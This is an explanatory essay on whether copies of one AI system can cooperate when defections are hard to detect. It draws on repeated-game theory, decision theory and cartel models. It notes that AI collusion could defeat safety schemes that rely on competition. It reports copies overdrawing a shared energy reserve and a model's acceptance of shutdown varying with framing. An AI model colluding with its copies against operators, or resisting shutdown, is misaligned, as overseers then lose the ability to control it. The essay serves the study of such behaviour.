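# Can many copies of one AI system cooperate when they cannot reliably detect each other's defections?

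## What is the problem, and what can a copy see of the others?

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the file can run it many times at once. Each running instance is a *copy*. It has the same weights as the others but its own *context*, which is everything it has received or observed so far, including its instructions, task, messages and the results of its actions. Companies now deploy copies as agents, which use software tools and act over many steps. These copies affect one another when they draw on the same computing budget, edit the same files or work on parts of the same job.

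Some encounters between copies are social dilemmas. Every copy does better if all contribute than if none does, but each does even better by holding back while the rest contribute. People in that position often cooperate because they expect to meet again, and anyone who cheats can expect worse treatment next time. But this works only if someone notices the cheating, and a copy may see only the total contribution, a sample of what the others did, or a noisy signal that no other copy sees.

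Cooperation of this kind can be good or bad for everyone else. When assistants of different users share an online service with a cap on requests, the service stays fast if they all hold back. When the pricing programs of rival firms stop undercutting each other, customers pay more. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, add that some proposals for AI safety rely on competition between AI systems and would fail if those systems colluded against their operators. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that reduced the single copy's own chance of success, according to Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Operators need to understand the same conditions for cooperation whether they want to encourage it or prevent it.

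### How copies with the same weights come to differ

Copies with the same weights have the same *policy*, the rule that maps what a copy has seen to an action, or to probabilities over actions. They therefore behave differently only because they have seen different things or because their actions are chosen partly at random.

Instructions alone can change the policy a lot. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for a public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally among everyone. Some prompts asked for a collective attitude and others for a selfish one. The same model then turned each strategy into a program, and the researchers measured how the program responded to every possible sequence of play by three opponents over seven rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5's collective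 programs cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These are averages over all possible histories, many of which would never come up in play, so they measure how far an instruction shifts a model, not how often such copies would cooperate in practice.

Differences in tasks and observations also make copies diverge, but less visibly. For example, one copy gets an error message that another never sees, or reads a file an hour after the other did, when somebody has already changed it.

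Copies can also diverge by chance. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks one by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Two copies with identical contexts can draw different tokens, and since each token joins the context for the next, a small difference can grow. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, but identical output is still not guaranteed. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and a change in the batch can change how the hardware adds up its numbers, which affects the rounding and occasionally the answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab.

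### Why one copy might hold back

A difference in context leads to conflict when something leads a copy to put its own result ahead of the group's. Training may have rewarded each copy for its own score. A copy may also serve one particular user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products already on sale that negotiate bills, dispute charges and make sales calls for one party against another. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, different people can deploy copies of the same software, and then two copies with the same weights have different clients. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a digital version of the overgrazed common, in which agents use up a shared API credit (a prepaid allowance of calls to an outside service) while each sensibly pursues its own principal's objective.

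The instructions may also give each copy its own goal. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity service running. The instructions did not ask any copy to protect the reserve. When demand exceeded the reserve's refill rate, the copies overdrew it, and their own service later suffered.

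None of these pressures matters if the copies share a final goal, meaning that each ranks outcomes by the same measure and does not care which copy benefits. ("Goal" and "care" are shorthand for the pattern of trade-offs a copy makes.) Such copies may still misunderstand one another or duplicate work, but none has a reason to cheat, so there is nothing to deter. Deterrence matters when each copy cares about its own outcome. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a related distinction between a model that favours future systems because it regards them as itself and one that favours them merely because they will pursue the same consequences.

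Having the same weights does not determine which situation holds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system's goals come from its system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories as well as its training, so a cluster of copies may have identical goals, competing goals, or some of each. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret, because a copy that cooperates out of concern for its group acts the same as one that cooperates because the group happens to want what it wants, until the copy's interests diverge from the group's. Perrault and Wilder argue that the copy that merely shares the group's goal should then stop cooperating.

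Perrault and Wilder tested models in a simulated economy where each instance earned credits to pay for its upkeep. They offered to give another instance 10,000 extra credits if GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to be shut down. The model accepted at a high rate when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise the same. Perrault and Wilder warn against applying these rates to other settings, because current models change their behaviour a good deal with framing.

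Training can also change whether a model identifies with its copies. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked five open-weight models whether an identical deployment elsewhere was "me". Before any added training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. The share was 80% after training on statements that the model is its objective, and zero after training on statements that it is one running process. The models were answering questions about short written scenarios, which is different from acting in a shared task, but the results don't support the assumption that copies treat each other as one party by default.

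### The running example

In each round, each of N copies either contributes or holds back. Its payoff is the share of copies that contributed, minus 0.5 if it contributed itself. Each copy therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if all contribute and 0 if none do. With ten copies, the payoffs are as follows:

| Other copies contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
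| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Holding back is better by 0.4 in every row. In general a copy that holds back saves the cost of 0.5 and loses the 1/N that its own contribution would have added to the share, so it gains 0.5 − 1/N. That is positive for any group larger than two and close to 0.5 for a large one. Meanwhile each of the other N − 1 copies loses 1/N, which for ten copies comes to 0.9 in all. Holding back is thus *defection*, an action that benefits the copy itself at a larger cost to the group. (With every payoff doubled and 1 added, this is exactly the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used.)

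If the copies instead shared the goal of raising the total, there would be no dilemma, because each contribution takes 0.5 from the copy that makes it and adds 1/N to each of the N payoffs, or 1 in total. Partial concern for the others would also be enough. In a group of ten, a copy that valued every other copy's payoff at 0.44 or more of its own would contribute without any threat.

That leniency is specific to this game, though. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two agents each choose a quality level for their half of a service, and the whole is only as good as the worse half. Each agent values the quality of the whole, plus a small bonus for choosing the lower level. Each therefore has a reason to go one step below the other, and they undercut each other until quality reaches zero. Lengthening the quality scale can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the stakes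 without changing the outcome.

### Repetition, with nothing hidden

Now let the same copies play round after round, with no known last round. This is a *repeated game*, and a strategy in it is a complete plan: what to do after every possible history. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a copy gives to the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away counts δ² as much as one now, and a payoff of 0.5 in every round for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − δ). An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each copy, such that no copy gains by changing its own strategy alone. (Whether a copy that shares its policy with all the others can change anything alone is a real difficulty, because their decisions may be correlated.)

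Suppose every copy sees exactly what every other copy did, and all follow the plan that Conitzer and Oesterheld give under its usual name, grim trigger: contribute as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection hold back for ever. A copy that keeps contributing gets 0.5 in every round. A copy that defects gets (N − 1)/N once, because all the others still contribute in that round, and 0 from then on. Contributing is at least as good when

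0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)/N,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (0.5N − 1)/(N − 1).

For ten copies the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44. For a thousand it is just under 0.5, and it stays below 0.5 however many copies there are. The threat is also credible. Once the others have stopped contributing, a copy that kept contributing alone would get 1/N − 0.5, which is negative, so it does better by carrying out the punishment.

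Neither group size nor the amount of information matters much here. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) use a game of the same form to show that one public bit per round, indicating whether everybody cooperated, can sustain cooperation in an arbitrarily large group, provided nobody ever acts by mistake. This works because any single defection flips the bit when everyone else cooperates.

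The benchmark identifies what is possible but doesn't predict what will happen, since everyone holding back in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. It is also unclear what δ to assign to a copy whose context may end with its task. Perrault and Wilder observe that repetition supports cooperation less if an agent places no value on the reputation of its future continuations. In the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve, but the copies drained it, as less patient users would have.

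### Seeing less

Real copies rarely get a list of who did what. They may see only an *aggregate signal*, which depends on the total of all actions and doesn't identify who took them. The standard example is a rate-limited service. When too many assistants send too many requests, the service slows down for all of them, and an assistant can tell that someone overused it but not who. Willis and colleagues use an aggregate signal in their games by showing each player only the number of cooperators in the previous round.

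A random sample reveals only some individual actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky model it as a *random audit*, in which each player's action is revealed with a fixed probability in each round. For coding agents, this might be a reviewer that opens one in ten work logs and posts what it finds. Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems that manage a company's resources to audit and monitor their subagents in a similar way.

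A noisy signal that each copy receives separately is worse than either for a group that wants to punish together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports on teams of agents that edited the same files at the same time, held different versions of them and silently overwrote each other's work. The median number of failures was 19 in teams that organised themselves and 4 in teams with work assigned in advance. When an agent finds its own lines missing, the cause may be carelessness or an accident of timing, and its teammates have not seen the loss.

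Game theorists separate these cases by who shares the evidence. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same signal of past actions, however crude, such as a count sent to everyone or an audit with posted results. Under *private monitoring*, each player has its own signal and does not know what the others saw, as when an audit's result goes only to the auditor. Players then have the extra burden of reasoning about each other's evidence. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) includes this in its definition of equilibrium, which requires a player's plan to be the best reply given its beliefs about what the others have privately observed.

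Copies also make mistakes, so the running example needs an error rate. In each round, each copy has an independent 0.05 probability of doing the opposite of what it intended. Payoffs and signals depend on what the copies actually do. This is the "tremble" in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, and for an agent it could represent a failed tool call or a misread instruction. Errors slightly reduce the incentive to defect, because a copy that intends to hold back succeeds only 95% of the time, and one that intends to contribute still holds back 5% of the time. The expected gain from defecting falls to 0.9 × (0.5 − 1/N), or 0.36 among ten copies.

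Such errors do far more damage to grim trigger. If ten copies all mean to contribute but each independently fails to 5% of the time, at least one fails in 40% of rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so permanent punishment would begin, on average, in the third round. Even a full list of actions no longer helps, because it shows what each copy did but not what it intended. Assuming independent errors is also generous for copies with the same weights, which may well misread the same ambiguous instruction in the same way.

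## If the copies share one policy, can one of them defect alone?

To check that grim trigger is an equilibrium, we suppose that one copy changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. This step is doubtful for copies of one AI system. If ten copies have the same weights and context, and their choices involve no randomness, all ten will do the same thing. Either all contribute and get 0.5 each, or all hold back and get 0. No copy can hold back alone and collect 0.9. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether it follows that a copy should contribute even in a single round, with no future and nobody watching.

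### The dilemma between replicas

Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) describes two prisoners who cannot communicate. Each may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Taking the thousand makes each prisoner a thousand dollars richer whatever the other does, but both do better if both leave it than if both take it. Lewis argued that this is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had published in 1969. In that problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand untouched. One way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks as you do is already such a replica, and Lewis allowed that a pattern of bits in a computer might be one too.

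Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by its effects, whereas under evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates it by how well things can be expected to go, given that the agent does it. In the running example, a causal reasoner does not contribute, but an evidential reasoner does if the other copies are similar enough.

The case for not contributing is easiest to see if the other nine copies have already acted and their choices are recorded in a log that the tenth has not opened. Nothing the tenth copy does will change the log, and contributing lowers its payoff by 0.4 whether all nine of the others contributed or none did. Lewis took this view of the prisoner's dilemma, no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

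Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, responds to the sealed log with an analogy. Suppose a pile of envelopes holds other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You are about to write 49, check your working, and write 39 instead. Your correction doesn't change the slips in the envelopes, but it changes what you expect to find on them, because the others did the same sum. Hofstadter thinks the dilemma works the same way. If reasoning leads one copy to hold back, it has already led the others to hold back, so the copy cannot sensibly expect to find nine contributions in the log. Leslie (1991) goes further and describes a person as "quasi-causing" what their double does. He concedes that this is not true causation, but thinks it is just as good for ensuring that something gets done.

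A causal reasoner can reply that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Suppose a harmless habit is an early symptom of a disease. Someone who gives up the habit has less reason to think he is ill, but he is no healthier. Evidential decision theory still seems to recommend giving it up, and several philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids this but still recommends cooperating with a replica. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) summarises the idea roughly as the agent choosing the logical fact of what its reasoning yields, which settles both its own act and the replica's. The patient gains nothing by dropping the habit because the disease does not depend on his reasoning, whereas nine copies do run the same reasoning as the tenth. A copy that reasons at the policy level therefore looks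 for the rule that gives the best result when every copy follows it. This requires an unusual notion of influence, and a causal theorist need not accept that a copy can influence a log written an hour ago.

Another argument for cooperating is that copies that cooperate get 0.5 each, while copies that reason causally get 0. Causal theorists can accept those figures. A causal reasoner that could choose before being copied would bind itself to contribute, because that choice would cause all ten copies to contribute. Once the copies exist, a promise by one binds only that one. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand at any time after birth.

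We can predict what a group of copies will do without settling this dispute, as long as we know how they actually reason. That depends on their training, and experiments can probe it. Hofstadter's own trial with people went against his theory. He sent twenty friends a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, and fourteen defected. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone would go through the same mental process as he did. He noticed that he leaned towards cooperating about a third of the time, took this as a forecast for the group, calculated that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much, and defected. He used the resemblance to learn about the others and then treated their behaviour as fixed, whereas Hofstadter's argument works only if players reason from their own decision to everyone's and rely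 on the others to do the same.

### How much correlation is enough

The copies need not be exactly alike. Let p be the probability that each other copy contributes if this copy contributes, and q the probability if it holds back. The difference, ρ = p − q, measures how far the copy's own choice is evidence about the others. A contributing copy expects (1 + (N − 1)p)/N − 0.5, and a copy that holds back expects (N − 1)q/N. Contributing is at least as good when

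(N − 1)ρ/N ≥ 0.5 − 1/N,

which rearranges to

ρ ≥ (0.5N − 1)/(N − 1).

For ten copies the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44, and for very large groups it approaches 0.5. An evidential reasoner above the threshold contributes in a single round.

Lewis stated the equivalent condition for his prisoners in terms of how reliably the replica matches. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the average reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005, barely better than chance. The running example requires more reliability because the gain from defecting is larger relative to what the others can contribute. With ten copies, a copy saves 0.4 by holding back and the others' contributions are worth at most 0.9 to it, so r is 4/9 and each other copy has to match about 72% of the time.

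The threshold for ρ is the same expression as the threshold for the discount factor δ under grim trigger with perfect detection, because each parameter gives the fraction of the others' contributions that a defector expects to lose. Under grim trigger, a defector receives those contributions in the present round, which has 1 − δ of the total weight, and loses them in all later rounds, which have the remaining δ. In a single round among correlated copies, suppose a copy could be sure that the others would contribute if it did. If it holds back instead, each of the others still contributes with probability 1 − ρ, so it loses a fraction ρ of their contributions on average. In both cases, the copy compares 0.5 with the lost fraction, δ or ρ, multiplied by (N − 1)/N.

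Despite the match, correlation (ρ) and patience (δ) support cooperation in different ways. Grim trigger can deter a causal reasoner from defecting, but only if the game continues and the other copies notice the defection. Correlation requires neither condition, but it has no effect on a causal reasoner. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, argues that one should cooperate if the problem recurs indefinitely and defect if it occurs only once. If he is right, δ can justify cooperation but ρ cannot.

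Independent errors don't change the threshold for ρ, as long as ρ describes what the copies intend. An error reverses the action a copy intended, so a copy contributes 95% of the time when it intends to contribute and 5% of the time when it intends to hold back. The difference between those rates, 0.9, multiplies both the saving from holding back and the implied change in the others' contributions, so it cancels out.

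What a copy already knows matters more. Suppose it knows that its policy is to contribute 70% of the time and that a separate random draw decides each case. It can't infer anything about the other draws from its own, so ρ is zero even though the policy is identical. Buresh put himself in this position when he fixed the group's rate at one third. The copy's choice can be evidence about what the others will do only if it treats the 70% rate itself as the thing it is choosing. It also needs reason to think the others run its policy, since another agent may merely claim to.

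A single value of ρ can be too simple as well. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who think alike except that Theodora stays somewhat indecisive when Dorothea is nearly certain. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Moving p from 0 to 1 raises Theodora's probability from 1/6 to 5/6, so ρ over the whole range is 2/3. Near p = 1, however, the curve is almost flat, so Dorothea cooperating slightly less often is hardly any evidence that Theodora will too. If nine other copies followed this curve in the running example, an evidential reasoner would do best to contribute about 87% of the time. Good but imperfect copies may therefore cooperate most of the time but still sometimes defect.

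Players who know they are alike can also come to doubt one another. Hofstadter describes a game his friend Bob Wolf invented, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice until a player notices a slight hesitation in himself and realises that everyone else is probably hesitating too. Once each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, pushing pays more on average.

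### Same policy, different contexts

One copy can defect alone while still following the shared policy, provided it has seen something the others have not, because a policy can map different contexts to different actions. For example, suppose ten copies share the policy "Contribute, unless your task is marked urgent." If three of them have urgent tasks, those three hold back while the other seven contribute, and all ten are following the policy.

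Roles have this effect. Suppose the prompts make six of the ten copies programmers and four of them reviewers, and that a copy's choice is evidence only about copies in its own role. A copy's decision then depends on the average of ρ over the nine other copies, because the payoff adds up their contributions. A programmer has five fellow programmers, so its average is 5/9, which is above the threshold. A reviewer has three fellow reviewers, so its average is 1/3, which is below it. The programmers contribute and get 0.1 each, while the reviewers hold back and get 0.6 each. If the roles mattered less, so that a reviewer's choice raised each programmer's probability of contributing by at least 1/6, the reviewers would contribute too.

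Private information works the same way. Suppose each copy has an independent 20% chance of finding an urgent flag on its task, and no copy can see another's flag. The flag doesn't affect the payoffs. A flagged copy is deciding only what flagged copies do, and any other copy has only a 20% chance of being flagged, so the flagged copy's ρ is 0.2 and it holds back. An unflagged copy has a ρ of 0.8, so it contributes.

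In practice, the copies' contexts always differ in some way, even if only in a timestamp or a user's name. A difference lowers ρ only if the policy responds to it, and a copy may not know which details of its prompt its policy responds to. Copies that work for different clients have better evidence of such a difference, because each copy's prompt may name a different party to serve.

### Choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

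Anyone who picked the rule before the flags went out would want flagged copies to contribute. Each copy averages 0.5 a round if every copy always contributes, but only 0.4 if flagged copies hold back. A flagged copy gains an expected 0.22 by holding back, but a copy is flagged only a fifth of the time. The other four-fifths of the time, it loses an expected 0.18 because flagged copies elsewhere hold back. A copy that reasons evidentially once it knows its situation can therefore reach a different decision from the best policy chosen in advance, even when all the copies reason alike.

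Decision theorists call a choice *ex ante* when an agent makes it in advance, and *de se* when the agent makes it from inside the situation, perhaps without knowing which copy it is or which occasion this is. They study the difference with games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something it once knew. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that copies fit this model, because when one agent runs in several places and one copy does not know what another just knew, the effect is the same as forgetting.

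The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3.

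When he arrives at an exit, he should assign a probability of 3/5 to it being the first, given his plan. If he picks a new rule for this exit and any later one, he does best to exit with probability 2/3, twice what he planned, although he has learned only what he expected to learn. The only rule he would not want to revise on arrival is to exit with probability 5/9, and the expected payoff of that rule at the start of the trip is only about 1.19.

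Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a way to avoid the paradox, in which the driver chooses only for the exit he is at and takes it as given that his "twin-self" at the other exit leaves with probability 1/3. Exiting and driving on are then both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. They do not claim that this is the only reasonable way to think at the exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was never a paradox, because the considerations at the planning and action stages differ.

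A causal reasoner takes the other self's behaviour as fixed, and in the driver's case this supports the best plan. In the dilemma between copies, the same reasoning leads to defection. The driver's two selves share one payoff, whereas each copy in the running example has its own.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether uncertainty about its own identity could lead a causal reasoner to the best policy in cases of the second sort too. They build on Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on *de se* choice, which deals with exact copies. To apply the idea to the running example, suppose a copy values only copy 1's payoff but cannot tell which of the ten copies it is. With probability 1/10 it is copy 1, and contributing lowers copy 1's payoff by 0.4. With probability 9/10 it is one of the others, and contributing raises that payoff by 0.1. The expected effect is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, so even a causal reasoner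 contributes.

That result depends on the copy not knowing which copy it is. If a prompt tells it that it is copy number 1, the result no longer holds, unless the copy still treats the others as copies it might be because they behave as it does. Cooper and colleagues take that possibility seriously and extend the method to imperfect replicas, but the extension requires the replica's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. If the replica's behaviour jumps at some threshold, then in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs about its identity reliably leads a causal reasoner to the best policy.

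How a copy should form those beliefs is disputed. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an AI system that half of all households install on one device and the other half on two. An instance could put the probability that it is alone in its household at 1/2, because half of households have one device, or at 1/3, because only a third of instances are alone. They say that, roughly speaking, causal reasoners will make good decisions if they use 1/3, and evidential reasoners if they use 1/2.

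### Splitting roles

Some tasks require the copies to act differently. Suppose a server has crashed and exactly one of ten copies should restart it. If the copies have identical contexts and no randomness, either all ten restart it or none does. In Hofstadter's version of this problem, one of twenty people can win a billion dollars, but only if exactly one of them replies. His solution is for each person to reply with probability 1/20. Exactly one person then replies about 38% of the time, whereas this would never happen if all twenty made the same fixed choice.

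This works only if the copies' draws are independent. Copies that must match each other while staying unpredictable to an opponent need a shared draw instead. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty kick. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets that pick, and picks again just before kicking. The shooter can score only if the two picks match. Using one coin toss for both picks guarantees that they match, whereas separate tosses would differ half the time.

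Labels divide work among copies more reliably than random choice does. If each copy has a number, the shared policy can assign a task such as a restart to copy 3. But the policy could also have copy 3 contribute nothing, so labels also make it possible for one copy to defect while the others cooperate.

In *Distributed Games*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999) describe a setting where one can work out the difference. Several users each send one software agent to every site on a network, and the agents play a prisoner's dilemma at each site, in random order. An agent knows its site, but if it has received no messages, it cannot tell whether its game is the first or the last. They prove that cooperation is an equilibrium when there are enough sites. In this equilibrium, agents cooperate until they receive a message. An agent that detects a defection broadcasts an alarm, after which everyone defects.

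Suppose there are two users and ten sites, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. One user sends ten copies of a program that ignores the site label (a "location-free" strategy, in Monderer and Tennenholtz's terms). If the program defects whenever it has received no message, the first copy defects. The user gains 1 in that game and loses 2 in each of the nine that follow, or 18 in all. A program that reads the label can defect at site 7 only. On average, 4.5 games are still to come, so the expected loss in later games is 9. Defecting leaves the user worse off in both cases, but using the label halves the loss in later games.

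### Where punishment is still needed

Copies that share a goal don't need the threat of punishment to cooperate, but they can still settle on a bad pair of choices. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time it makes the second. Both choices can be wrong even though changing only one would not improve the result. Two copies in that position need a common plan.

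Punishment is also unnecessary among copies that reason evidentially or at the level of policy and whose ρ is above the threshold, since they contribute anyway. If their choices match perfectly, no copy can defect alone, so the threat of punishment deters no one. But errors would still set off punishment, which does damage, so such a group does better without grim trigger.

Punishment has work to do when copies have their own payoffs and either reason causally or have contexts different enough to push ρ below the threshold. Partial correlation then reduces how much the threat has to achieve. For evidential reasoners in a repeated game with perfect detection and no errors, where every copy contributes under the plan, grim trigger works when

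0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N.

In a group of ten copies with a ρ of 0.2, a flagged copy needs a δ of about 0.31 instead of 0.44. A copy that reasons causally needs 0.44 however similar the copies are. Both figures assume that the other copies can recognise a defection. When errors are possible again, the others cannot tell a flagged copy that holds back on purpose from one whose tool call failed.

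## Can a noisy total that everyone sees support punishment in a small group?

Cartels face the same difficulty. Each member agrees to sell less than it would like so that prices stay high, and a member that secretly sells more gains at the others' expense. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can hold together when its members can see only a noisy market price and not each other's sales.

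### A price war that nobody provoked

In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each privately chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, but it also depends on a random shock to demand that no firm observes. So a low price may mean that a firm overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

The firms follow a plan with a *trigger price* and a fixed punishment length. They start by producing their shares of a restricted total and continue as long as the price stays at or above the trigger. If the price drops below it, they all switch to the larger outputs of ordinary one-off competition, where each firm's output is its best reply to the others'. They produce these larger outputs for the fixed time, regardless of the price, and then return to the restricted outputs. A firm that overproduces earns extra profit now but raises the chance of a price war. The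 restricted outputs are an equilibrium when these two effects exactly balance for every firm.

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so when the price drops, they all know that demand was weak. They still fight the price war because a firm that kept its output low while the others raised theirs would lose profit. They would all be better off if they skipped the price war together. But if they expected to skip it, overproducing in normal times would carry no risk, and no firm would have a reason to restrict its output.

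Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, prove a general result that makes the same point. When signals are noisy, a player's average gain from any deviation in equilibrium can be no larger than

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signals' probabilities, and payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies with the group's actions over the game. If everyone always cooperated, the variance would be zero and the scheme could not deter defection for even a tiny gain, so some rounds have to go worse than others.

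In Green and Porter's model, sudden price wars keep a cartel going, though economists had often taken them as a sign that it was breaking down. Green and Porter suggest the American rail freight industry of the 1880s as a case and illustrate the model with figures close to Porter's estimates for it. In that illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, so a war breaks out about once a year and the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

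### What false alarms cost ten copies

In the running example, a count replaces the noisy price. After each round, all ten copies learn how many of them failed to contribute, but not which ones or why. With 5% errors, a copy averages 0.475 a round when all intend to contribute and 0.025 when all intend to hold back. The difference, S = 0.45, is how much more a copy earns per round under cooperation than under punishment. The gain from defecting, g, is 0.36.

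Suppose the copies treat a certain number of failures as an alarm. Let p now be the probability of an alarm when all intend to contribute, and q the probability when one copy defects. After an alarm, the copies switch to holding back for ever with some probability α, which they choose in advance, and otherwise carry on as before. Let v be the average surplus per round over punishment, with later rounds discounted. Then

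v = (1 − δ)S + δ(1 − αp)v,

because the copies get S now and keep v afterwards unless a false alarm ends cooperation. A copy that defects once gains g now but raises the chance of permanent punishment by α(q − p). Defecting doesn't pay if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δα(q − p)v.

Punishment is costly to everyone, so the copies should set α only just high enough to deter, which makes the two sides equal. Substituting this into the first equation gives

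v = S − g/(q/p − 1).

This formula comes from Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. The second term is the payoff lost to false alarms, which depends on how many times more likely an alarm becomes when someone defects. The discount factor only determines whether the scheme is possible, since α can't exceed 1.

| Failures that raise an alarm | False alarms (p) | Detection (q) | Best surplus | Lowest δ |
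|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40.1% | 96.8% | 0.195 | 0.76 |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 35.5% | 0.335 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 6.8% | 0.377 | 0.94 |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.397 | 0.99 |

When the alarm is set to go off at two failures, a defection makes it 4.1 times as likely to go off. False alarms reduce payoffs by 0.115 a round, about a quarter of the gain from cooperation. With perfect detection and no errors, the copies needed a δ of only 0.44 to sustain cooperation and lost nothing to false alarms.

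More patience doesn't reduce this loss if the threshold stays the same. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of alarms the copies need to act on falls from 44% to 4%, and cooperation lasts 287 rounds on average instead of 26. But a copy with a δ of 0.99 also cares about a future ten times as long, so it loses correspondingly more when cooperation ends.

Patience allows a stricter threshold. A round with exactly one failure is 1.9 times as likely if one copy defected as if none did. For three failures the ratio is 5.7, and for all ten it is 19. High counts are the best evidence of defection, but they are so rare that punishing them deters defection only if the punishment is very severe. Even an alarm that required all ten copies to fail would leave a surplus of 0.43 rather than 0.45, and it would work only if δ were within about two trillionths of 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that threshold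 tests of this kind become close to useless in much larger groups.

Rare, severe punishment is also best in general, at least when all players follow the same strategy after every history. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that the best such scheme in Green and Porter's model can be simple, with two output levels and two sets of prices that determine when to switch between them. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010) quotes a later survey by Pearce, which explains that punishing more signals more mildly wastes punishment on signals that distinguish poorly between good and bad behaviour. After each round, the best plan therefore either starts afresh or moves to the worst equilibrium available. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, call this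 the "bang-bang" property. For the ten copies, the worst equilibrium is to hold back for ever, because a copy that holds back averages at least 0.025 whatever the others do.

The advantage of strict thresholds depends heavily on errors being independent, though. Suppose that in 2% of rounds a shared fault, such as an outage, stops all ten copies from contributing. The best surplus falls to 0.30 with the alarm at two failures and 0.24 with the alarm at three. With the alarm at four, cooperation is no longer possible at any δ, because nearly all alarms come from the fault. The copies could agree to excuse rounds in which all ten failed, since independent errors almost never cause that. But an ambiguous instruction that causes three or four copies to fail at once would still look like defection.

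### Slower reports and unequal roles

The formula assumes that the copies learn each total immediately and that they all suffer equally from a punishment. Relaxing either assumption can reduce the loss.

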